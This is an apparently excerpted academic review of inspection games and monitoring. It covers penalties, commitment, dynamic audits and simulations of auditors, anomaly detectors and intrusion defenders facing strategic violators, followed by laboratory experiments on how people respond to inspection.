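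The result depends on the small game's simplifications, one of which is that the penalty affects only the violator's payoffs. According to *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), the two players' payoffs are not independent in this way, least of all in tax evasion. Suppose a tax office keeps the fines it collects. In the four-cell game, a fine of 4 would then raise the inspector's payoff from catching a violator from −1 to 3, and the violation rate would be 7.1 percent. With a fine of 9, the rate would be 5.3 percent. A heavier fine makes inspecting more profitable, so fewer violations are needed to make it worthwhile.

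*Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game from studies of criminal justice, most of them British. It also finds that the severity of punishment can affect offending, though rewards for law-abiding people reduce offending more reliably. In Avenhaus and Zamir's accounting game, where the inspector can choose among many thresholds, theft becomes rarer as the penalty rises.

### Announcing the rule

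Tsebelis's result also requires the violator to choose without knowing the inspection rate. If the inspector instead announces a rate of 0.21 and the violator believes it, a violation brings 1 − 5 × 0.21 = −0.05 on average, so the violator complies. The inspector then pays only for its inspections.

| | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Inspector's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 4, no announcement | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
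| Penalty 9, no announcement | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Penalty 4, announced and believed | just above 0.2 | 0 | about 0.2 |
| Penalty 9, announced and believed | just above 0.1 | 0 | about 0.1 |

With an announced rule, a heavier penalty reduces inspections without allowing more violations, much as Becker's calculation suggests. The violator is no worse off, since its average payoff is 0 in all four rows. Von Stengel proves that commitment always helps the inspector in games of this form if the inspector prefers compliance to violation at the announced rate.

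The inspector has a reason to abandon an announced rule, because once the violator complies, every inspection reduces the inspector's payoff by 1 and finds nothing. An announcement therefore needs something that binds the inspector to it.

Von Stengel's inspector uses a "roulette wheel", a randomizing device whose odds others can verify. Without one, people find it hard to tell whether an inspector is keeping its promise. An inspector who keeps a promise to inspect one time in five still has about an 11 percent chance of making no inspections in ten occasions. Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining*, suggests handing the decision to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who does not bear the further costs. He also mentions numbered traffic tickets that nobody can erase. Once an officer has written down the licence number, the driver gains nothing by threatening the officer.

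Concern for the future can replace a formal commitment. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studies one long-lived inspector facing a population of short-lived, not fully rational would-be offenders. In this model, a forward-looking inspector gets the same payoff as one who can commit. The payoffs in the table help explain why. An inspector who stops inspecting saves 0.2 per occasion, but loses an extra 0.8 on every later occasion if people notice and the game returns to its old equilibrium. An official about to change jobs has less reason to care about those later losses.

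A threshold monitor can be a commitment. An automatic alarm with a fixed level stays equally sensitive after a quiet year, so a violator can treat it largely as a fixed condition rather than a strategic opponent. But if the operator can raise the level or ignore the alarm whenever nothing seems to be happening, Tsebelis's objection applies again.

Some inspectors do better without a commitment. In *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, Leshem and Tabbach (2012) consider violations that are visible at once, such as an oil spill or a theft, but where the authority still has to investigate to catch the violator. The violator acts first, and the authority then decides how hard to investigate. Because catching the violator recovers part of the damage, the authority investigates large violations harder even without a commitment. A violator who foresees this keeps the violation smaller.

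Leshem and Tabbach compare this authority with one that commits to the same effort for violations of every size. Commitment is worse if sanctions are low, because violators then hardly respond to the announced effort. It is better if the cost of investigating rises only slowly with effort, because an uncommitted authority would then reduce its effort sharply in response to a slightly smaller violation, and violators would exploit this. They assume that the authority cannot announce a schedule in which effort rises with the size of the violation.

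The violator in this model holds back, like a thief who stays just below an alarm level. Leshem and Tabbach suggest that this restraint may explain tacit truces between police and organised crime. They also use the model to interpret the rise in violence in Mexico after President Felipe Calderón launched a campaign against drug trafficking in late 2006.

### Announced rules that run over time

Von Stengel studies commitment by an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to use over a longer series of days. The inspector announces the same inspection odds it would use without commitment. The violator now complies while inspections remain and starts violating once they run out, so the inspector never catches anyone.

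With three days, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain, the inspector uses its inspection before the last day half of the time, and the violator can then act without being caught. If the inspector loses half as much from a caught violation as from an uncaught one, committing to an announced rule reduces its average loss from 0.8 to 0.5. The remaining loss arises because the violator can see when the inspection has been used.

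Von Stengel mentions that a treaty could fix the overall frequency of inspections instead of their number, with a public device randomly choosing when to inspect. A small calculation suggests how much this could help. If the penalty is twice the gain, a single inspection over three days still leaves the violator an average gain of 0.4. If each day instead has a separate chance of inspection just above one third, violating has a negative expected payoff every day, so the violator never acts. Both schemes average about one inspection, but the daily draws require two or three about 26 percent of the time.

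A threshold monitor also raises false alarms, which hurt honest operators. In Avenhaus and Okada's *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (1992), the inspector first announces a complete sequential test, including every combination of readings that will set off an alarm. The operator then decides whether to violate and, if so, how to spread a violation of fixed total size over time. If timing does not affect the payoffs, only the overall chances of a false alarm and of a missed detection matter.

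If timing does matter, Avenhaus and Okada suppose that an immediate alarm would cost a violator *b* and an honest operator a smaller amount *f*, and that these costs shrink at rates *v* and λ the later the alarm comes. Write *L* for the detection delay and γ for the false-alarm interval. For low rates, the violator complies if

*b*(1 − *vL*) ≥ *f*(1 − λγ)

For each γ, the inspector looks for the test that minimizes the longest average detection delay the violator can cause. The inspector then announces the test with the largest γ at which the violator still complies. Engineers already judge alarms by γ and average detection delay, and in this model there is also a strategic reason to do so.

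The formula approximates exponential discounting with a straight line, which is accurate only if *vL* and λγ are small. Where the two sides are equal, *vL* can be small only if *f* is close to *b*, meaning that a false alarm hurts an honest operator almost as much as a true alarm hurts a violator. Otherwise the result depends on the whole distribution of alarm times, not just the average. The violator in this model also cannot change its plan after seeing how the test is going.

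An alarm can come too late to be useful. In *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus therefore add a critical time, the longest a violation may go undetected before the agreement has failed. They look for conditions under which a given number of error-prone inspections can deter both violators who can use what they learn during the year and violators who cannot.

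A simple case shows why that difference matters. Suppose the critical time is three months, a stocktaking ends the year, and the inspector has one other check. Neither inspection makes errors, and a late discovery brings no penalty. If the check is hidden, the inspector can hold it at the end of March, June or September with equal probability. Any violation then has at least a one-third chance of timely discovery, so a penalty of more than twice the gain deters it. If the violator can see the check, no penalty is large enough to deter a violation, because the violator can wait and start right after a check in March or June. If the inspector always holds the check in September, the violator can start in January.

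### Inspecting past offenders more often

Inspectors who deal with the same people repeatedly can base future inspection rates on past results. *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) traces this idea to a 1982 proposal by Landsberger and Meilijson to divide taxpayers into two groups, one audited rarely and the other often. An audit that finds cheating puts the taxpayer in the often-audited group, and an audit that finds compliance puts the taxpayer in the rarely audited group. In equilibrium, taxpayers in the rarely audited group cheat, and those in the often-audited group comply to get out of it.

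In 1984 Greenberg added a third group, whose members are audited in every period and can never leave. If people are patient enough, this scheme can make violations as rare as the inspector likes, however few audits it can conduct. Solan and Zhao look for the best scheme when people are less patient. Their inspector watches two agents but can inspect only one per period. In one example, an agent's payoff is 1 for an uncaught violation and -0.7 for a caught one, and everyone values the next period 10 percent less than the current one. An agent who thinks only of the current period complies if the chance of inspection is at least 59 percent, but the inspector cannot inspect both agents that often.

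If the inspector ignores history, its best policy is to deter one agent and let the other violate all the time, which gives a total discounted loss of 10. The best scheme of Greenberg's type reduces the loss to 7.456, and Solan and Zhao's scheme reduces it to 0.36.

The threat of constant audits is not enough to achieve this, because an agent who violates once and then complies forever loses nothing from later audits. The inspector also has to offer honest agents something they could lose. In Solan and Zhao's scheme, this is an occasional period in which an agent with a clean record can violate without risk. The inspector postpones these periods and permanently withdraws them from anyone it catches violating earlier. When the chance of inspection is 50%, a violation today brings 0.15 on average, and the risk of losing a future gain worth a third of one violation is enough to deter it.

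No scheme can prevent every violation in this game, because at least one agent must start with an inspection rate below 59 percent and can profit by violating once. Many real inspectors could not openly tolerate violations, but they might offer honest parties a different reward, such as a lower fee. Any such scheme requires the inspector to recognise returning parties.

### The penalty needed when the violator chooses the pace

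Most of these games let the violator choose whether and when to violate, but not how fast. Suppose each unit of damage is worth *g* to the violator, and the only cost is a penalty *F* when the alarm sounds. At a pace of μ units per minute and a detection delay of *T*(μ) minutes, the violator's average profit is

*g* · μ*T*(μ) − *F*

The violator will choose the pace at which μ*T*(μ), the damage before detection, is greatest. Deterrence therefore requires

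*F* > *g* × the greatest damage before detection

A penalty based on a fast theft may be far too small to deter a slow one. With a false-alarm interval of a million minutes and a perfectly tuned CUSUM, a thief who takes 1 litre a minute gets 24 litres on average, so a penalty worth 100 litres is more than enough. A thief who slows down to 0.0033 litres a minute gets 768 litres and keeps 668 after paying the penalty. To deter an insider who watches the charts, the penalty must be worth at least about 500,000 litres with one CUSUM tuned to 1 litre a minute, 3,500 litres with four CUSUMs, and 500 litres if the operator adds the random audits to the single CUSUM. It would have to be higher still if the thief could take a large amount just before the alarm.

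The greatest damage under perfect tuning grows with the square root of γ, so making false alarms a hundred times rarer without losing deterrence requires a penalty ten times as heavy. This is a form of Becker's trade-off between the probability and severity of punishment, and it works only while penalties can still rise. Solan and Zhao note that many American states limit the daily fine on a firm, and that heavy fines do great harm when courts convict innocent people. If the pipeline thief can pay no more than the value of 300 litres, even a perfectly tuned CUSUM deters him only if γ is below about 152,000 minutes, which means a false alarm at least every 105 days.

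The condition assumes that the violator continues until the alarm. If the violator can stop earlier, the penalty times the chance of paying it has to exceed the gain for every plan, however short. Whether this requires a larger penalty depends on the alarm rule. In the powder store with a single-week limit of 2.4 kg, a thief who takes 1 kg a week faces an 8 percent chance of an alarm every week, regardless of what happened before. A penalty worth 12.4 kg makes this theft unprofitable whether it lasts one week or continues until the alarm.

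A CUSUM needs time to accumulate evidence, which helps a thief who stops. With the settings used for the powder store and the chart at zero, taking 1 kg sets off an alarm in the same week only 0.6 percent of the time. If the thief then pauses and nobody can connect a later alarm to the theft, the penalty has to be worth more than 160 kg to deter the theft. About 10 kg is enough against a thief who steals steadily and never stops. So an alarm that works better against steady theft can work much worse when the thief can stop without consequences.

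The effect of discounting also depends on the alarm. Suppose a thief steals at an even rate, discounts the future at 10 percent a year and knows that discovery will come after exactly five years. To deter this thief, the penalty has to be about 30 percent heavier than for one who does not discount. At 50 percent a year, which might describe someone desperate for money, it has to be about 4.5 times as heavy. If discovery is equally likely at every moment, however, discounting reduces the expected gains and the expected penalty by the same factor, so the penalty needed does not change. Random audits therefore have an advantage over fixed dates against impatient violators.

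Penalties have no effect on a violator whom nobody can identify or reach. The inspector cannot deter such a violator from trying, but can still limit the damage by stopping the violation sooner.

### Steps too small to punish

So far the inspector has penalized every violation it detected, but punishing can harm the inspector too. Schelling discusses threats of massive retaliation against small encroachments, where the threatening side doesn't want to retaliate either before or after the encroachment. A rival can exploit this reluctance by going slowly. *Salami Tactics* (2021) quotes Schelling's description of an intrusion that begins "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then grows by imperceptible degrees. Schelling's example is a child who is told not to go into the water and begins by putting in only its feet. The term "salami tactics" dates back at least to the late 1940s,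 when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have sliced away his rivals' parties like salami.

Unlike the fuel thief, who relies on measurement error, this violator may take every step in full view of the inspector. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from each step and would lose 10 by carrying out its threatened response. Responding to a single step is not worthwhile. After twenty steps the inspector has lost 20, but responding cannot recover that loss, and the next step will again take only 1. The accumulated loss therefore does not by itself make the threat credible. The inspector has a reason to respond only if doing so prevents more than ten further steps or protects its reputation.

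One remedy is to give up the choice. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling compares this to an army that burns the bridge behind it and so leaves its enemy the last chance to avoid a battle. A computer system that automatically locks an account after a fixed number of violations works similarly, as long as nobody can easily override it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling doubts that anyone can firmly commit to a figure like $2.07½, because a numerical scale has few natural stopping places apart from round numbers. Commitments to a principle are more convincing. Any numerical threshold that people enforce faces the same difficulty, because an inspector who excuses a reading slightly above the limit will find it hard to explain why the next one is different.

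Another remedy is a smaller response. According to *The Art of Commitment*, tanks are not very credible against rioters because the threat they pose is too large, and a mildly electric bumper protects a tank better. In the example above, an inspector would willingly carry out a response that lowers its payoff by 0.5 if the response prevented even one more step.

Graduated penalties, which rise with the size of the violation, also give existing violators a reason not to do worse. Economists call this marginal deterrence, and the modern literature on it starts with Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974). Under a flat penalty, a thief who expects the alarm at any moment has no reason to take less than all the fuel within reach.

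If the penalty depends only on the latest step, though, the violator can still take small steps. With the single-week limit in the powder store, a theft of 0.1 kg sets off the alarm about 1.1 percent of the time. If the fine covers only the powder taken in the week of the alarm, it has to be more than 93 times the value of that powder to deter the theft. For a theft of 3 kg, 1.4 times the value is enough.

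A penalty based on the total stolen removes this advantage. Suppose the alarm leads to a full count and the thief has to pay for everything missing. A thief who takes 0.1 kg a week will have about 9.3 kg when the alarm sounds. Any fine above the value of the missing powder makes the theft unprofitable, whatever the pace. If the investigators can prove only half of the loss, the fine per proven kilogram has to be more than twice the value of a kilogram.

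This remedy requires a record of the total, which a customs patrol lacks. It also fails if the violator can split the steps among names or companies that the inspector does not connect. It complicates the inspector's task as well, because, as von Stengel notes, a penalty may include repaying all earlier gains, but such a penalty is usually not proportional to the reward for the next theft, so the inspector can no longer ignore how many thefts have already succeeded.

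## Simulations of monitors facing strategic violators

Each theorem about pace covers one kind of monitor and one kind of violator, because the equations soon become too hard to solve with more. Real inspectors combine rules, so a regulator may have an audit calendar, a limit on the size of a discrepancy, a minimum amount of evidence and a policy of looking harder at anyone who seems suspicious. Researchers who cannot solve such a mixture as a game can still program it, run it many times against violators with fixed instructions, and count the violations that go undetected. The results cover only the strategies that were programmed, whereas a proof about best responses covers every strategy the model allows. A simulation can therefore show that a rule can be evaded, but it cannot show that a rule is secure, because a cleverer violator might escape even if the inspector caught all the simulated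 ones.

### Twelve rounds of compliance reports

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that must report a figure about itself twelve times. The setting loosely follows the EU's Digital Services Act, under which very large online platforms publish reports every six months, so the twelve rounds stand for six years. The true figure is a share between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 in most runs and changes a little at random each round. The company reports a figure and the number of cases behind it. The auditor checks some rounds and learns the true figure in those.

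An honest report based on a sample differs from the truth by chance, so the auditor accepts small gaps. It flags a report only if the gap is larger than

1.96 · √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

where *r* is the reported figure and *n* the number of cases. This acceptance band is wide enough to contain about 95 percent of honest sampling errors. For a figure near 0.5 and 1,000 cases, the square root is 0.0158 and the band is 0.031. With 100 cases the band is 0.098. If the company overstates its figure by 0.05, the auditor flags the report when it covers 1,000 cases and accepts it when it covers 100.

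Burnat and Davidson program five ways of misreporting:

- **Constant bias** adds 0.05 in every round.
- **Selective bias** adds 0.05 in rounds without an audit and reports the truth in the others.
- **Thin evidence** cuts the number of cases from 1,000 to 100 and adds 0.05 whenever the true figure is below 0.40.
- **Best of five** makes five noisy estimates of the true figure and reports the highest.
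- **Delay** reports the figure from two rounds earlier.

They set these against five audit policies, with 30 random seeds for each pairing. The table gives the average number of rounds before the auditor flags a report, and the "exposure", which is the size of the misstatement multiplied by the number of cases, summed over the unaudited rounds. For example, eight unaudited rounds with 1,000 cases and a bias of 0.05 give an exposure of 400. The runs with thin evidence start at 0.30, so that the company uses its trick in every round.

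| Audit policy | Constant bias: rounds before detection | Constant bias: exposure | Selective bias: exposure | Thin evidence: rounds before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, in round 6 | 5.0 | 550 | 550 | never |
| Every third round | 2.0 | 400 | 400 | never |
| Four random rounds, published in advance | 1.3 | 400 | 400 | never |
| Every third round, at least 500 cases | 2.0 | 400 | 400 | 2.0 |
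| Rounds 5 and 9, then every round after a gap above 0.04 | 4.0 | 200 | 500 | never |

The auditor always catches constant bias at the first audit, so the figures in the first column measure only how soon that audit comes. The random schedule looks better than the regular one partly because the regular one starts late, in round 3. If the auditor chose the first audit at random from the first three rounds and then audited every third round, the average wait would be one round. This fits Diamond's nearly regular schedule for hidden inspections.

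None of the five policies ever caught selective bias. The random schedule failed because the auditor chose the rounds at random but then published them.

### Keeping the draw private

Burnat and Davidson then let only the auditor see the random draw. The company knew that four of the twelve rounds would bring an audit, but not which. They tried two simple strategies for the company. In the first, the company added 0.05 in every round, and the auditor caught it after 1.3 rounds on average. In the second, the company guessed four audit rounds at random, told the truth in those and added 0.05 in the other eight. It lasted 2.1 rounds on average. With both strategies, the auditor caught the company in all 30 runs.

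The second strategy had almost no chance, because a company that lies in eight rounds escapes only if its guess matches all four audits, which has a 1 in 495 chance. It would do better to lie less often, since it escapes two times in three if it lies in one round and 42 percent of the time if it lies in two. If a company loses all its gains when the auditor catches it, its best choice is to lie in two rounds. Its average gain is then 0.85 times the gain from one undetected lie, compared with 0.67 for lying in one round and 0.02 for eight. A private schedule would make this company lie less often but would not make it honest, unless detection also brought a penalty.

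### A minimum sample and escalation

Requiring at least 500 cases exposed the thin evidence at the first audit. A company could respond by reporting on exactly 500 cases, but the band would then be 0.044, too narrow for a bias of 0.05 though still wide enough for one of 0.04. The minimum did not address bias in unaudited rounds, and it would also penalise an honest company that has only 300 cases.

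Escalation worked well against constant bias. The first audit came late, but the auditor then checked every remaining round, which halved the exposure compared with regular audits. The auditor checks a company only twice if neither audit finds a gap, which saves effort for suspicious cases. Escalation was nearly useless against selective bias. The two scheduled audits found no gap, so the auditor made no further checks, and the company had ten rounds in which to misreport.

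When evidence was thin, the auditor did escalate, because the gap of 0.05 was above the suspicion level of 0.04. It then checked eight rounds in a row and flagged none, since each gap fell within the band for 100 cases. Monthly limits on missing nuclear material have the same weakness, because they judge each month separately. Pooling the eight reports would have given the auditor 800 cases and a band of at most 0.035, narrow enough to expose the bias. Pooling even the four regular audits would have been just enough, with a band of at most 0.049. Burnat and Davidson did not test a pooled rule.

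The simulation also understates the company's risk of being caught, because it calculates the biased report directly from the true figure instead of drawing 100 cases. With sampling error, chance would push about 17 percent of the reports outside the band, and four audits would catch the company about half the time.

Burnat and Davidson do include sampling error in a separate test of honest companies, with 1,000 cases per report. A single audit flagged about 5 percent of honest reports, as intended, but over four audits the auditor flagged 16.5 to 19.5 percent of honest companies at least once. A wider band that allows for the number of audits reduced this to 6.5 percent or less. With the wider band, the auditor still caught constant bias at the first audit, but under regular audits took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to catch a company that reported the best of five estimates.

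Burnat and Davidson do not assign payoffs to either side or solve for an equilibrium. The simulated company has no reason to prefer one strategy to another, faces no penalty when the auditor flags it, and carries on misreporting afterwards. They chose the bias of 0.05 and the tenfold cut in cases to expose the rules' weaknesses, not to match any platform's behaviour. A regulator can learn from the benchmark that a published calendar leaves a gap, but not how many companies would exploit it or how many would hold back for fear of a fine, because the simulation leaves out the companies' motives.

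### Thresholds for a water network

Research on industrial control systems does give both sides payoffs. The violator typically falsifies sensor readings to damage a plant, and the operator compares the readings with a model of how the plant should behave. The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) describes the operator's basic problem as a trade-off between damage and false alarms.

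Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, add timing to this problem. In their example, an attack on a water network does more damage when demand is high. The operator first chooses a threshold. The attacker, who knows the threshold, then chooses the hour to start and continues until the alarm.

If a false alarm costs 8, the best fixed threshold detects an attack after six hours. The attacker starts in hour 9 and does 99 in damage. The operator also gets about ten false alarms a day, which cost another 83. That is a lot, but in this example six hours of undetected attack cost more than ten investigations.

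Ghafouri and colleagues then let the operator change the threshold during the day, at a cost of 10 per change. The best schedule is very lenient up to hour 11, very strict from hour 12 to hour 15, and slightly less strict after that.

| | Fixed threshold | Time-varying threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's best starting hour | 9 | 13 |
| Damage before detection | 99 | 39 |
| Cost of false alarms and threshold changes | 83 | 100 |
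| Operator's total loss | 182 | 139 |

The improvement comes from accepting more false alarms at the hours when an attack would do the most damage and fewer at other times. It does not depend on surprise, because the attacker knows the whole schedule in advance. Varying the threshold helps only when the cost of each change is low, and at a cost of 45 or more the best schedule is a fixed threshold. The model leaves out attackers who stop before the alarm and start again later, which might make a schedule with long lenient periods less effective.

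### Drawing the threshold at random

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which surprise matters. The operator draws a new threshold at random for each period. The attacker fully controls the readings, so it can stay just below any threshold it knows, but it gains nothing if it triggers the alarm.

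Suppose the operator has two thresholds. With the strict one, it loses 2 per period to false alarms and limits the damage from a hidden attack to 3. With the lax one, it loses 1 to false alarms and allows damage of 5. An operator who always uses the strict threshold therefore loses 5, and one who always uses the lax threshold loses 6. In equilibrium, the operator uses the strict threshold 40 percent of the time, and the attacker tries the larger attack 20 percent of the time. The larger attack succeeds with probability 0.6, so it does 3 in damage on average, the same as the smaller one. The operator's average loss falls to 4.4, of which 3 is damage, the same as under a permanently strict threshold, and 1.4 is from false alarms.

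Umsonst and colleagues prove exactly when randomising can be part of an equilibrium. If moving from the laxest threshold to the next one down would add false alarms that cost more than the greatest hidden damage at the laxest threshold, the operator should always use the laxest. In the example, this would happen if false alarms at the strict threshold cost more than 6 per period.

### Stealing data at a chosen speed

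The attackers in these two games choose when to strike or how hard. *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (Caulfield, 2025) studies a thief inside a computer network who wants to copy out 20 units of data. The thief chooses a route and the number of rounds over which to spread the copying. The defender sets the traffic level that triggers an alert on each link. An alert on the thief's route ends the theft, but the thief keeps the data that has already left the network.

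Caulfield computes an equilibrium in which both sides randomise and the thief gets about 1.1 of the 20 units. With more data to steal, the thief takes 280–350 rounds instead of 40–50, but the rate of copying and the amount stolen hardly change, because the alert usually comes long before the thief has finished. Noisier traffic lets the thief copy faster and steal more.

Two assumptions skew the results in opposite directions. The first is that every alert exposes the theft. Caulfield points out that real staff may dismiss an alert as false, which would give the thief more time. The second is that the defender loses a fixed amount for every round the theft goes unnoticed, however little data is stolen in that round. This exaggerates the harm from slow theft and gives the defender a reason to set stricter alerts than the amount of stolen data would justify.

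### Harm while the detector stays silent

Engineers also calculate the most harm an attacker can do without setting off an alarm, whatever its motives. These bounds usually assume that the attacker knows the detector's settings and controls the sensor readings. Such an attacker can stay just below a limit on single readings forever, but to evade a CUSUM it must keep its average deviation within the allowance.

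*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) finds that a CUSUM permits a smaller lasting deviation than a limit on single readings whenever the CUSUM's allowance is lower than that limit. In one example with two measured quantities, the single-reading limit is 4.6 at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent and 9.2 at a rate of 1 percent, while the CUSUM's allowance is about 2. Both detectors use squared errors, so the CUSUM reduces the largest possible lasting deviation by a factor of about 1.5 in the first case and 2.1 in the second.

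An attacker can still cause large deviations in a system monitored by a CUSUM. In *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems*, Gualandi and Papadopoulos (2023) simulate a weight on a spring and measure how far an attacker could push it from its proper position, as a share of the displacement possible with no detector. If the false-alarm interval is longer than 150 readings, or 7.5 seconds, the share is above 20 percent. To bring it down to 10 percent, the operator has to accept a false alarm at least every 60 readings, or three seconds. In these runs the attack lasts as long as the false-alarm interval, so a longer interval also gives the attacker more time.

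No operator can investigate an alarm every three seconds. Gualandi and Papadopoulos suggest a second detector that tracks how often the first one sounds, but an attacker can evade it by causing alarms at the normal rate. With a false-alarm interval of 30 readings, an attacker who caused no alarms could move the weight by 14.4 units, and one who kept alarms close to their usual frequency could move it by 15.45, only about 7 percent more. An attacker therefore loses little by causing no alarms, but the second detector could flag their absence, since about eleven would normally occur over the same period.

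The physical limits of the controlled system sometimes do more to limit harm than the detector does. When Gualandi and Papadopoulos greatly weakened the motor that moves the weight, the detector prevented almost none of the remaining harm, because the motor could not push the weight far even without a detector.

An operator may be able to lower the threshold somewhat without causing many more false alarms. In *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026), the bound on harm falls linearly with the threshold. The paper tests thresholds below the level at which false alarms never occur, using 1,000 randomly generated systems. With a specially designed estimator, the operator could often go a quarter below that level and add few false alarms. This result assumes that ordinary disturbances have a known maximum size. The fuel pipeline's normally distributed errors have no such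 maximum, and the damage there grew with the square root of the false-alarm interval.

### Interventions at random moments

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) models an intruder who has already entered a computer network and moves through it towards a target. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of step-by-step decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance.) The defender intervenes at random moments, once per unit of time on average, and alarms play no part between interventions. The intruder makes two moves per unit of time on average. Each move therefore has a two-in-three chance of coming before the next intervention, and the intruder completes a path of *n* moves with probability (2/3)^*n*, which is 44 percent for two moves and 13 percent for five.

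The defender also chooses a few points in the network to protect, and is certain to detect an intruder who enters one of them. Kouam and Rass calculate the best points to protect against an intruder who can see the defender's choice, one who knows nothing about it, and one whose beliefs the defender has influenced by leaking information. They use attack maps of two industrial robots and of Unguard, a test network with deliberate weaknesses.

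In the map of one robot, so many routes pass through a single point that the best protection was the same against all three intruders. Unguard has many alternative routes, and the best points to guard depended on what the intruder knew. Guarding five well-chosen points reduced the intruder's chance of success to 9 percent, compared with 27.5 percent when the defender guarded only the shortest path.

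The interventions come at random, but the defender does not choose the protected points at random. Kouam and Rass rule out random placement because organisations find it hard to carry out, but one of their examples suggests that this restriction can increase the intruder's chance of success. In the example, an intruder succeeds with probability 0.80 on either of two short routes and 0.35 on a longer one, and the defender can protect one point. An intruder who sees the protected point takes an open short route and succeeds with probability 0.80. If the defender instead tossed a coin to choose which short route to protect and kept the result secret, the intruder's chance of success would be at most 0.40 on any route.

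Kouam and Rass do not compare random interventions with regular ones, but a short calculation suggests that neither is always better in this game. If the defender came exactly once per unit of time, an intruder would complete five moves in 5 percent of the intervals, compared with 13 percent under random timing, which sometimes leaves a very long gap. For a path of two moves, regular visits would be worse, with the intruder succeeding in 59 percent of intervals rather than 44 percent. The usual argument for random audits is that the violator cannot plan around them, but it does not apply here because the intruder never chooses when to start.

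All these probabilities are for a single interval, so they understate the risk from a patient intruder. An intruder that has an unprotected path of five moves and must start again after every intervention still has a 76 percent chance of reaching the target within ten intervals. The defender in the model does not learn from earlier interventions, so it cannot use the repeated attempts to locate the intruder.

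## Laboratory and field studies of how people respond to inspection

The simulated companies and intruders followed fixed instructions, so they cannot show whether people notice the gaps in a monitor or bother to use them. Researchers have studied this in the laboratory, where they pay people to play inspection games with known equilibria, and in the field, where they compare places that police or regulators inspect in different ways. Field studies have real stakes and give violators more ways to respond, but nobody knows the exact payoffs.

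### Inspection games played for money

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes an experiment with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Half could steal and half could inspect. The potential thieves first earned an average of about 22 euros in a quiz. In each of 30 rounds, the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, in which case the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspector was assigned one potential thief and could pay 5 points to inspect, which earned 10 if that person had stolen. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

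In equilibrium, the inspection rate equals the thief's gain divided by the penalty, or 83 percent with the low penalty and 20 percent with the high one. The theft rate equals the cost of inspecting divided by the reward, or 50 percent in both cases. The next table compares these predictions, which are Tsebelis's, with the range that contained the middle half of the rounds. Some participants started with the low penalty and others with the high one.

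| | Equilibrium | Low penalty first | High penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

When the penalty was high, inspections fell by roughly 10 to 17 percentage points, rather than the 63 the theory predicts. Theft also fell, by about 20 points, although the theory predicts no change.

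These departures from equilibrium cost the players money. With the low penalty, inspectors checked a little over half the time, so a theft earned about 1.7 points on average and every potential thief should have stolen. With the high penalty, inspectors checked about 42 percent of the time, so a theft lost about 5.5 points on average, yet more than 40 percent of the potential thieves stole.

One explanation is that 15 rounds at each penalty are too few for participants to learn from. They saw only what happened in their own group, and the groups changed every round. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, compared the players' choices with a model in which people respond to the average of their opponents' past choices, and concluded that people learn slowly in inspection games. Participants' limited experience is the experiment's main weakness as evidence about, say, a tax office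 and a firm that have dealt with each other for decades.

Rauhut and Junker tried to identify the kind of mistake people were making by simulating players whose decisions were partly random. Players who merely misjudged how often the other side stole or inspected did not reproduce the observed pattern, but players whose whole decision was about half calculation and half noise came close. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are poor strategists. This seems plausible, but the simulation is weak support because such noise pulls every rate towards 50 percent, and most of the observed rates were already not far from that. The model also leaves out people who would rather not steal, however much they would gain.

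The theory also predicts that if inspectors earn more for catching a thief, they will inspect as often as before and theft will fall. Rauhut (2015) tested this in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, with 200 people playing a similar game. Theft fell, but inspections rose. In both experiments, changing one side's payoffs shifted the other side's behavior in the predicted direction, but it also shifted the first side's own behavior, which the equilibrium rules out.

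Bonuses for honest people are a harder test of the theory, because it predicts that they backfire. Suppose the inspector in the four-cell game must pay a bonus of 1 to anyone it inspects and finds complying. Inspecting an honest party now costs it 2 instead of 1, so it is willing to inspect only if violations are more common, and the equilibrium violation rate rises from 10 to about 18 percent. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) compared fines and bonuses experimentally in *Encouraging Compliance*. Fines reduced violations, as predicted, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory implies. Rewarding good behaviour is therefore probably less likely to backfire than the equilibrium suggests.

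### What people infer from a heavier penalty

Tsebelis's argument requires potential violators to foresee that inspectors will relax when the penalty rises. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) asked people what they expected. Their preregistered online experiment had 675 participants in groups of three. One member of each group could take about 9 euros that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, chose the chance of detection, from 25 to 85 percent, and higher chances cost more. Depending on the group, the enforcer, the third member or a random draw determined the sanction. The potential taker knew the sanction but not the chance of detection.

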